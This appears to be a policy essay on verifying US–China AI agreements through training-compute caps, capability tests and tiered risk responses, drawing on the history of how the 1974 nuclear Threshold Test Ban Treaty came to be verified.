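One reply is that unsolved measurement problems give a treaty's opponents their best argument. The US Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds, so 34 of its 100 members can block one, and opponents may need to persuade only a few undecided senators that it is unverifiable. Van der Vink and Paine blame politics for the delay to a test ban, but they wrote that technical limits had "once" seriously constrained progress. They also report that in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. Opponents of a ban would have had less reason to refuse better data if it could never change the argument.

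The other reply is that political openings are short. McGuire's example supports this, because a government that began work on testing methods after the Cuban Missile Crisis would have had nine months. Daley's example can be read the same way, since the 1963 opening came when seismologists still could not reliably identify underground tests, and the treaty left those tests out. Nobody can know whether better instruments would have closed the gap between three inspections and seven.

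The current opening between Washington and Beijing could also close soon. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to it. The trade truce faces a deadline in January.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) therefore recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they found the political will. People need to be prepared too. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, warns that future negotiators may lose the capacity to conduct talks while talks are stalled. Although Daley holds that politics decides, he wants joint testing to start now, before treaty positions harden, in short cycles that testers can revise as AI changes.

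### What would separate the views

The most useful historical cases are those where measurement improved while the same leaders stayed in power and relations between the rivals changed little. Measurement probably mattered if those leaders then accepted a limit they had refused, and politics probably mattered if their country's position changed only when a new government took office. The 150-kiloton limit offers some evidence that politics mattered, since the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a margin of error that the Reagan administration called inadequate. The two influences are usually hard to separate, because a government that is becoming interested in a limit is also more likely to pay for better instruments.

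In the AI talks, officials who object to a limit could state in advance what evidence would satisfy them. Daley similarly proposes that both sides agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, and that independent teams repeat the tests. If testers met the officials' standard and the officials then raised an equally serious new objection, the politics-first view would be right about that government. If the officials dropped their objection, the technical work would have removed an obstacle.

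The modest exchange can be judged without a treaty, by whether CAISI, a Chinese laboratory or a developer changes how it tests models within a year or two because of something it learned in the talks. If none does, the exchange will have failed by its supporters' own standard.

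## The case for limiting something other than tested capability

Both arguments so far concern limits on what a model can do in a test. An agreement could instead limit something easier to count, especially *training compute*, the computation used to train a model. Inspectors would have less need to test a rival's models, but governments would still have to decide how much computation is too much. Liu Chong, a scholar at a Chinese state institute, doubts that any fixed line would last. He proposes common terms for AI risks and responses that change as the risks do.

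### How to count training compute

Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure the work this takes in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of words and word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion words and fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 followed by 24 zeros.

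An inspector can check the first count against a second one based on the hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed on average, 5,000 chips need about 35 days for the run above. If the developer declares only this run, but electricity records show the data centre working at the same rate for 70 days, the other 35 days need an explanation.

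Several governments already use training compute to pick out models that deserve extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, a rough consensus is forming around a higher figure of 10²⁶. South Korean law uses that figure as a reference point, and the framework of TC260, China's standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems near the same level. These thresholds trigger extra duties but prohibit nothing. Still, American and Chinese officials could start from a number they both recognise, which they cannot yet do for hacking ability.

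### Proposals for a cap

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would cap the compute used to train AI models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. They chose to limit training compute partly because governments could then act before a dangerous model exists. They argue that the cap should be low because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

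Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Because developers can improve a finished model by training it further, the draft also caps additional training at 10²³ operations, including on models that predate the treaty. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have banned both.

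The draft also shows how much countries must agree on before anyone can count operations. Chips can work with longer or shorter numbers, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers could claim that each operation counts as only half of a 16-bit one. The draft closes this loophole by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also defines a training run broadly enough to include reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings.

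Unmonitored groups of chips could have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a banned training run from scratch would be impractical. But they could reach the 10²³ cap on further training in six months, so the rule on chips protects that cap much less well.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the one from Scher and colleagues. Four specify a cap on training compute, and the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵, while Aguirre, and separately Miotti and colleagues, would license runs from 10²⁵ and ban them above 10²⁷. The other four proposals are mainly about verification and don't specify a cap. Some of the variation reflects different aims, but much of it probably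 comes from uncertainty about how much training produces a dangerous model.

### How a rival could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into checking the computation that a country declares and looking for computation that it does not. They describe six ways of doing it:

- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do
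- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

The sensors would work much like the electricity records in the example above. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that it produces the claimed result. They would then check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. To do this without stealing the model, they would need equipment that both countries have vetted.

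Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices those answers rely on do not exist yet or have not been tested against someone determined to cheat. They expect that a state could evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

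A country could also hide chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this is where verification is most likely to fail. They use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it deliberately looked only at large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

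Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment looks unusual on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government actively hides its chips, nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

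How much this matters depends on the cap. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach a cap of 10²⁷ operations, and hiding so many chips for so long would be difficult. A cheater could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ in the same time with 100 chips in a container. A low cap leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but it is much harder to check.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three firms make the specialised memory they need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the treaty. The initial declaration would be awkward for China, however, because Washington would learn how many restricted American chips have got past US export controls.

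### What escapes the count

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. The largest group of chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could perform that many in about a week. At the high end, the compute needed would fall that far in less than two years.

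Scher and colleagues accept this problem and propose restricting research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could monitor them through interviews and intelligence. But banning research demands much more than capping training, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown interest in a ban. Without one, the cap would have to fall every year.

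Training compute is also an imperfect guide when comparing models from the same period. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because it focused more on the later stages of training. A treaty that ranked models by training compute would have treated GPT-4.5 as more dangerous than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

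A developer can also stay below a cap on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute on running the model than would normally be efficient. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the model in the opening example, this would be under 6 × 10²² operations, which is below even the draft treaty's lower cap but large enough to require monitoring.

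*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, is another problem for the compute count. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability without the training that produced it. The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the compute the larger model uses to write answers would apparently not count. Inspectors could partly correct this, because monitored runs may use only approved methods, but they would still have to recognise distillation.

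The largest gap concerns *inference*, the running of a finished model. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries it many times and keeps the best answer, can do things you would not predict from its training compute. *Beyond Training* found that no existing compute rule attaches a duty to inference. Scher and colleagues say that their design works only if governments act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, because after that governments would also have to control the model's use. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was not a catastrophe, but the agents ran on existing models, which a limit on new training would leave in use.

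Governments could extend the count to inference. The accounting in Baker and colleagues' paper already covers any use of thousands of chips for several months, whether to train a model or to run one. The count would still miss smaller uses, and a hacking campaign may need far fewer chips. Developers may also learn to train across many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, warns that inspectors could then no longer ignore small data centres.

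These weaknesses do not all count equally against a cap. Training a leading model from scratch still takes thousands of chips, and a rule covering such runs would apply to the projects most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before. It would do much less to stop a developer from getting more hacking ability out of an existing model, which is closer to what has alarmed both governments this year.

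### Responses instead of a red line

Liu Chong argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He wants a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, instead of an abstract red line. Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (최, 30 September 2026) summarises his proposal from a report in the South China Morning Post.

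The two countries would first need what Liu calls a common language. Governments, companies and researchers on both sides would agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Liu says this would not require a shared industrial policy or any exchange of core technology or model parameters. He wants the arrangement to be modest enough to survive if the technological competition gets worse.

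The proposal is not neutral. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, arguing that most leading American models are closed to outsiders. Chinese companies would have less to reveal under such a rule, since many of them publish their models. The proposal is not an official position, although it came days after the summit and resembles Yuyuan Tantian's proposed agenda for the November talks.

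Liu's summary does not specify the levels, but the hacking test can show how they might work. If a model retrieved 30 of the 100 files, its developer might have to tell its own government. At 50 files the government might notify the other side, at 70 the developer might have to add agreed safeguards, and at 90 it might have to stop training. If new defences made the same attacks less harmful, the two governments could raise these thresholds.

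Errors would be less serious under a four-level scheme. A lucky run could put a government in breach of a treaty with a single red line at 60 files, whereas with four levels it might lead to an unnecessary phone call. But the governments would have to negotiate four lines instead of one, and the top one would effectively be a red line. In September, Bessent ruled out a pause, so the upper levels would probably be the hardest to agree on.

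The scheme also needs someone to decide when a model has reached a level. If each government judges its own companies, it has an incentive to report a low level. If each judges the other's companies, it needs access to their models, which brings back the problem Liu hoped to avoid by not exchanging technology. The incident channel raises the same issue on a small scale. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two categories, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, and that any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Incidents affecting nuclear command are a sensible top level, and they may be easy to judge because the harm would be obvious. The lower levels, where a model has shown a worrying ability but has not yet done anything, depend on tests.

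Terms can also go out of date. On 14 September China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a year after the previous update, and Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that the new version revised the classification of risks. This supports Liu's view that fixed rules become outdated quickly, but a common language would also need regular revision, and both governments would have to approve each change.

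### Using capability tests to set a compute limit

Compute limits and capability tests complement each other better than either complements a fixed rule. Compute is easy to count but is a poor measure of danger, which tests measure better, though their results are harder to check. Imprecise tests are also less of a problem when testers use them to set a general limit than when they use them to accuse a particular developer.

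Baker and colleagues suggest combining compute verification with capability testing by requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities at regular intervals of training compute. A treaty might require a test at 10²⁵ operations, for example, and another each time the total triples. Inspectors would verify the compute to make sure no test was skipped, and the test results would determine whether training could continue. Inspectors would still need a way to verify those results, and the equipment used to monitor compute might help.

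The other combination uses tests to choose the compute cap. Testers would run the agreed hacking test on models whose training compute they know, find the smallest amount of compute that produces a dangerous score, and set the cap some way below it. They would not need access to any secret model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would be a natural pair to start with, since they are a Chinese and an American model that are both free to download and took similar amounts of compute to train. If both fell just short of the dangerous score at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a cap of 10²⁴ would leave about a fivefold margin.

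If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a fivefold margin would disappear in about 18 months, so the two countries would have to repeat the tests at least once a year. Testers might also fail to draw out a model's full ability and set the cap too high, so they would need a wider margin from the start. For most leading models, training compute is unpublished, so testers would need confidential figures to extend the comparison to them.

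Someone must also have the power to change the cap. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A government about to benefit from an outdated cap could therefore block a lasting change by withholding its approval. The treaty could instead cut the cap automatically by a factor of three every year unless both governments agreed, after a joint test, that a smaller cut was safe.

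## How the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests came to be verified

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. That equals 150,000 tons of TNT, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country knew how to measure the other's yields well. Both began observing the limit in 1976, but they did not settle how to measure each other's explosions until 1990, and for much of the time in between the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

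### Five weeks in Moscow

In March 1974 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in principle to seek a ban on tests above some yield, without choosing a figure. In May a team of American experts flew to Moscow for what Washington called "technical discussions". The team expected to stay a few days but stayed five weeks and produced a complete treaty, as its deputy leader recalls in Ifft, *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

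The talks went quickly partly because scientists from either side could walk up to a blackboard in the middle of a formal meeting and argue their case. The American team also included two university geophysicists who represented no agency and sometimes corrected entrenched government views. But the foreign ministers had already decided there would be a limit, and the experts had to finish before a summit in July.

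The experts left the size of the limit to the summit. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the US chose 150 mainly because it would disturb the American weapons programme least. Both countries could test larger weapons until the limit began to apply on 31 March 1976. The director of one American weapons laboratory later testified that the United States had used that time to collect the data it needed for its next strategic warheads.

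The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as putting out oil well fires, and planned to dig a canal with them. This created a problem with no technical solution, because a device for such work is essentially the same as a weapon, according to a White House fact sheet in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The negotiators moved these explosions into a separate treaty, which Brezhnev and President Ford signed in May 1976. Any explosion inside a declared test site counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful, with the same cap of 150 kilotons on each. Neither government had to judge the other's intent, a requirement that defeated the 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

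### What the two sides promised to tell each other

Both governments planned to check compliance with the limit mainly with their own seismic stations. They knew these would give only rough estimates of yield, so they attached a protocol to the treaty for exchanging data. Each country would describe the boundaries and geology of its test sites, including the density of the rock and the depth of the water table. For every geologically distinct area, it would also state the yields of two explosions, which the other side could compare with its own recordings. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an official American account reposted by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that neither country had previously agreed to give the other data about its nuclear testing programme.

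The exchange would take place only when the two countries ratified the treaty. The US Senate received it in July 1976 and did not approve it for 14 years.

Designers could not predict exactly how powerful a new device would be, so a test planned at 145 kilotons might come out at 155. The Soviet side suggested an understanding on such cases, which became known as the "whoops" clause. After discussions in 1974 and 1976, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States warned that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a wider attempt to evade the limit.

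The understanding gives no figure for "slight". It also covers only a country's errors in predicting the yield of its own explosions. Most of the trouble came from errors in measuring the other side's explosions, and the two governments had no rule for those. If an American seismologist estimated a Soviet test at 200 kilotons, the treaty gave no way to decide whether that was evidence of a breach or ordinary measurement error.

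### From seismic wave to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out *P waves*, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away record them. Analysts turn each recording into a *magnitude*:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. Analysts average the magnitudes from many stations and then find the yield, q, in kilotons, from a second formula:

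M = a + b log₁₀ q + bias correction

Seismologists fit the constants a and b to past explosions whose yields they know. The American formula came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction adjusts for rock that transmits seismic waves more or less efficiently than the rock at those sites.

In 1965 the United States exploded 80 kilotons on an island off Alaska in a test called LONGSHOT. When analysts put the test's average magnitude into the Nevada formula without the correction, they got 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield.

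The US government's values for a and b are secret, but as an illustration, suppose a is 4 and b is 0.8. The Nevada formula then predicts a magnitude of 5.52 for 80 kilotons and 5.98 for 300. The waves from LONGSHOT were therefore only 0.46 magnitude units stronger than those from a Nevada explosion of the same size. Because magnitude is logarithmic, this small difference led to an overestimate of 220 kilotons. Subtracting 0.46 from the magnitude would have given the right yield, but finding that correction required knowing the true yield of at least one explosion at the site.

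The error came from Nevada's unusual geology. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1988) explained in the *Executive Summary* of its study of seismic verification that the rock deep beneath the Nevada site is very hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that carries waves well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from abroad than an American one of the same yield.

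Like the bias in an AI test, this error would not shrink with more measurements of the same kind. Scientists could predict its direction from physics, but the size of the correction was still uncertain.

### How the error turned into an accusation

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a bias correction. It recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

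Caution of this kind could make a legal test look like a violation. If the Kazakh rock had the same bias as the LONGSHOT site, which it may not have had, a 150-kiloton test would have looked like about 560 kilotons with no correction and about 290 with half of the right one. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, one of the two geophysicists on the 1974 delegation, and his colleague Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 had all been close to 150 kilotons. People who believed that Moscow was cheating had put them at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

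The United States and Britain also disagreed about the yields of Soviet tests. British seismologists allowed more fully for the difference in rock and got lower yields for the same tests. Ifft says these "yield wars" lasted for years, until experts accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. The two close allies had no reason to deceive each other, but they had made different assumptions about rock that neither had sampled.

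The charge of cheating reached the public through leaks, mostly to conservative newspaper columnists. Scientists had warned the White House that the estimates would be uncertain, but Ifft says the White House was unprepared for the criticism. Government scientists could not refute the charges, because the data were consistent with yields above or below 150 kilotons. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, based an argument on alleged Soviet violations. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of violations, often calling them "likely".

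American officials usually described the accuracy of seismic estimates as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But by the same statistics, a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less. A 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five, and the chance of this happening in three such tests in a row is less than 1%. A new weapon took an average of five to ten tests to develop, according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1988 talk by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. A country that cheated would therefore probably have produced at least one suspicious reading.

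This reasoning applies only to random error. If the Americans had corrected too much for the Kazakh rock, every Soviet test would have looked smaller than it was, and Soviet designers could have exceeded the limit for years without raising suspicion. The Air Force panel therefore had reason to prefer a small correction, but officials had less reason to treat the resulting estimates as their best guess.

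By 1987, analysts had better statistics. Of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974, about ten looked larger than 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number looked too large. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that random error would produce this pattern if both countries had kept to the limit. In February 1987, Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, had told the Senate much the same about Soviet tests. Its testimony carries extra weight because a weapons laboratory had little to gain by clearing the Soviet Union.

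General William Burns, who ran the US arms control agency, still told Congress in June 1988 that Soviet violations were likely. Asked why, he said the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "That is why we say that it is likely". He was treating a weakness in American measurements as evidence against the Soviet Union. Under an agreed compliance rule, he would have needed evidence that a test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

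Nobody outside Russia has proved that every Soviet test stayed within the 150-kiloton limit. Ifft wrote decades later that he still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded it, by accident or on purpose, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

### The data that nobody could have

By the late 1970s the two governments were deadlocked. Calibration data would have reduced the doubts about Soviet yields, but under the protocol the two sides would exchange those data only on ratification, which the doubts made harder. Ifft calls it bizarre that both countries accepted the limit without the checks that everyone had considered essential.

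The treaty also faced political obstacles. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban and feared that senators would attach conditions that made one impossible. The Reagan administration would not discuss further limits until the treaty was completed, and meanwhile argued that the United States could not verify it. Ifft adds that the treaty never had many supporters in Washington. People who wanted to keep testing feared it would lead to a complete ban, while many arms control advocates thought it distracted from one.

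In June 1988 the governments exchanged the calibration data without ratifying anything, which they could have done at any time in the previous twelve years. However, a government that suspected the other of cheating might reasonably have doubted its figures, and the original protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared. Many experts therefore told Congress that the exchange would be of little use unless the receiving side could validate the numbers.

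### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists got American instruments into the Soviet Union before the US government did. In 1979 Washington proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet government accepted. But the United States withdrew the offer because the equipment fell under new controls on technology exports, which it had meanwhile imposed over the invasion of Afghanistan.

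In May 1986 the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that July NRDC scientists began installing three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. Cochran described this as the first time the Soviet Union had let American scientists in to work on verifying arms control. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985, so there were no nuclear explosions to measure. Soviet engineers set off chemical explosives of known size near the site so that seismologists could see how well the ground carried the waves. One station clearly recorded a ten-ton blast 255 kilometres away.

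The stations later moved away from the test site. By October 1988 there were four, one at Obninsk, and an American university consortium was negotiating to install 20 more. Seismologists disagreed over how well results from a few places could predict a national network's performance. But the stations removed one common objection, that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments on its soil.

### Measuring at each other's test sites

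The Reagan administration wanted to rely instead on CORRTEX, its on-site cable method. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Equipment on the surface measures how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Near the explosion, a more powerful bomb drives a faster wave, so engineers can work out the yield from the speed and the type of rock.

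American officials called this a direct measurement, but van der Vink and Paine object that it also infers yield from the movement of the ground. Because the radius a shock wave reaches grows with roughly the cube root of the yield, misjudging a distance of ten metres by one metre makes the estimate wrong by about a third, or 50 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test. The shape of the bomb's container and the time window that engineers analyse can also affect the estimate. On data from an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, one window gave an average of 110 kilotons and a slightly shorter one gave 60. The engineers knew which window to use because they had tested in that rock before.

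The claimed accuracies, as uncertainty factors, were:

| Method | Factor | Where 95% of estimates of a 150-kiloton test should fall |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, site not calibrated | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several types of seismic wave, site not calibrated | about 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic waves, site calibrated | about 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons, in familiar rock | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

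The second row depends on combining P waves with two other kinds of seismic wave that travel along or near the surface. If three methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2 and their random errors are independent, averaging them reduces the factor to 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Averaging does not remove a bias that all three share. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore called calibration the most important single improvement and said CORRTEX could provide it. If a foreign team measured a few explosions at the site, seismologists could rely on distant stations afterward.

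The administration based its figure for CORRTEX on four experiments in Nevada and had no experience of Soviet rock. Moscow suspected that a foreign cable so close to a bomb could reveal its secrets. In September 1987 the two governments agreed in principle to test methods together, though Washington favoured CORRTEX and Moscow seismic measurement. By December the Soviet side had dropped its objection, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each country would measure at least one explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotons at the other's site, and the method would go into the treaty if it proved accurate. President Reagan said publicly that he hoped the results would persuade Moscow to accept routine use of CORRTEX, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

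In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Soviet engineers had developed a cable method similar to the American CORRTEX, so at both sites the host and visiting teams each took measurements with their own system. The Soviet Union also recorded the Nevada test on its distant seismic stations.

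The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that the seismic stations the Americans had dismissed put it at 140, as planned, clearing the United States of a violation. American officials insisted that the test was legal. If the yield was 140, CORRTEX was 11 to 16% too high, well within its claimed accuracy. A single explosion cannot show which method is better, and TASS had an obvious motive to mock the American one. But the Nevada test did show that an accurate instrument can make a legal test near the limit look illegal.

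The best independent evidence came a year later, in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Four of the recent tests had been large enough for a station in Norway, thousands of kilometres away, to record a type of surface wave, and all four seismic measurements were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Four tests are a small sample, and outsiders had to trust the published yields. The Soviet Union had also given the US government the yields of five past tests and of its joint experiment. The US government refused to release them, although the Soviet Union had agreed to publication.

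Many participants thought personal contact mattered more than the instruments. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, an archive of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories. People who volunteer memories for such an archive tend to have enjoyed the work. Still, according to Russian veterans in Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, thousands of scientists from both sides worked together over the following years.

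### The rules that followed

Negotiators finished a new protocol in June 1990. It appears with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), and it opens with 32 definitions, including what counts as one test: explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second. A country that wanted to check a rival's test gained several rights:

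- For a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it could measure the explosion from a nearby hole.
- It could also, for such tests, record the explosion at seismic stations inside the other country. Three American stations served this purpose, in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington State.
- Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to take rock samples and confirm the conditions of the test, though above 50 only if it did not use the nearby hole.

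The protocol also kept the calibration up to date. If the other country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, inspectors could use the cable method on two of its largest tests below that size. If it wanted to explode a bomb in an unusual arrangement that might make the cable's readings unreliable, inspectors could demand a *reference test* in a standard arrangement. They would measure the reference test up close, record both tests from a distance, and use the reference test to interpret the unusual one.

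These rules depended on the planned yield that the testing country declared. A government could have declared 30 kilotons for a 200-kiloton test to keep inspectors away. But distant stations would have easily detected such a large explosion, and an estimate within a factor of two is enough to expose a sixfold understatement. The less precise remote estimates therefore guarded against false declarations that would have prevented the more precise on-site measurements.

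### Whether measurement caused the delay

Van der Vink and Paine blame policy for the long delay and think American seismologists could measure Soviet tests well enough from the start. The standard for accuracy did become stricter even as measurement improved. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty, which would be about 2.5 under the stricter convention used for later figures. They reasoned that a single illegal test would bring little military benefit and that a series would be detected. Seismologists could do considerably better by the time the Reagan administration rejected seismic methods.

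Ifft agrees that political factors prevented ratification, but he takes the measurement problem more seriously. The uncertainty was real, the scientists knew about it in 1974, and without the exchange of data they could not answer the charges that followed. He concludes that unresolved accusations can severely damage any agreement, however well designed. He also thinks quick negotiations depend mainly on political leaders setting a clear goal, so he is closer to van der Vink and Paine than his stress on verification suggests.

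Neither account alone explains why the deadlock ended in 1990. The Reagan and Bush administrations had refused to ratify the treaty, saying they could not verify it, and they asked the Senate to approve it once they had on-site measurement. That is some evidence that measurement mattered to them, although they had also chosen which measurement would satisfy them. Soviet acceptance was mainly political. CORRTEX was no less intrusive in 1987 than before, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was far more open to inspection. One Soviet official told Paine that Moscow accepted the American approach to avoid offending Washington while it sought cuts in strategic weapons and in conventional forces in Europe.

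### What the agreement made possible

The limit came 14 years before an agreed way of checking it, and both governments kept testing under it. Shared measurement allowed the two countries to ratify the treaty they had signed, but it did not produce the limit and was not a condition for observing it. The US Senate, which had twice failed to consent to ratification, did so unanimously in September 1990, and the treaty and its companion on peaceful explosions entered into force on 11 December. Each government gained a legal right to place instruments beside the other's bombs. By February 1990, after the data exchange and the joint experiment but before the new protocol, the Bush administration had softened its charge of "likely" Soviet violations, saying instead that "past evidence suggested" some.

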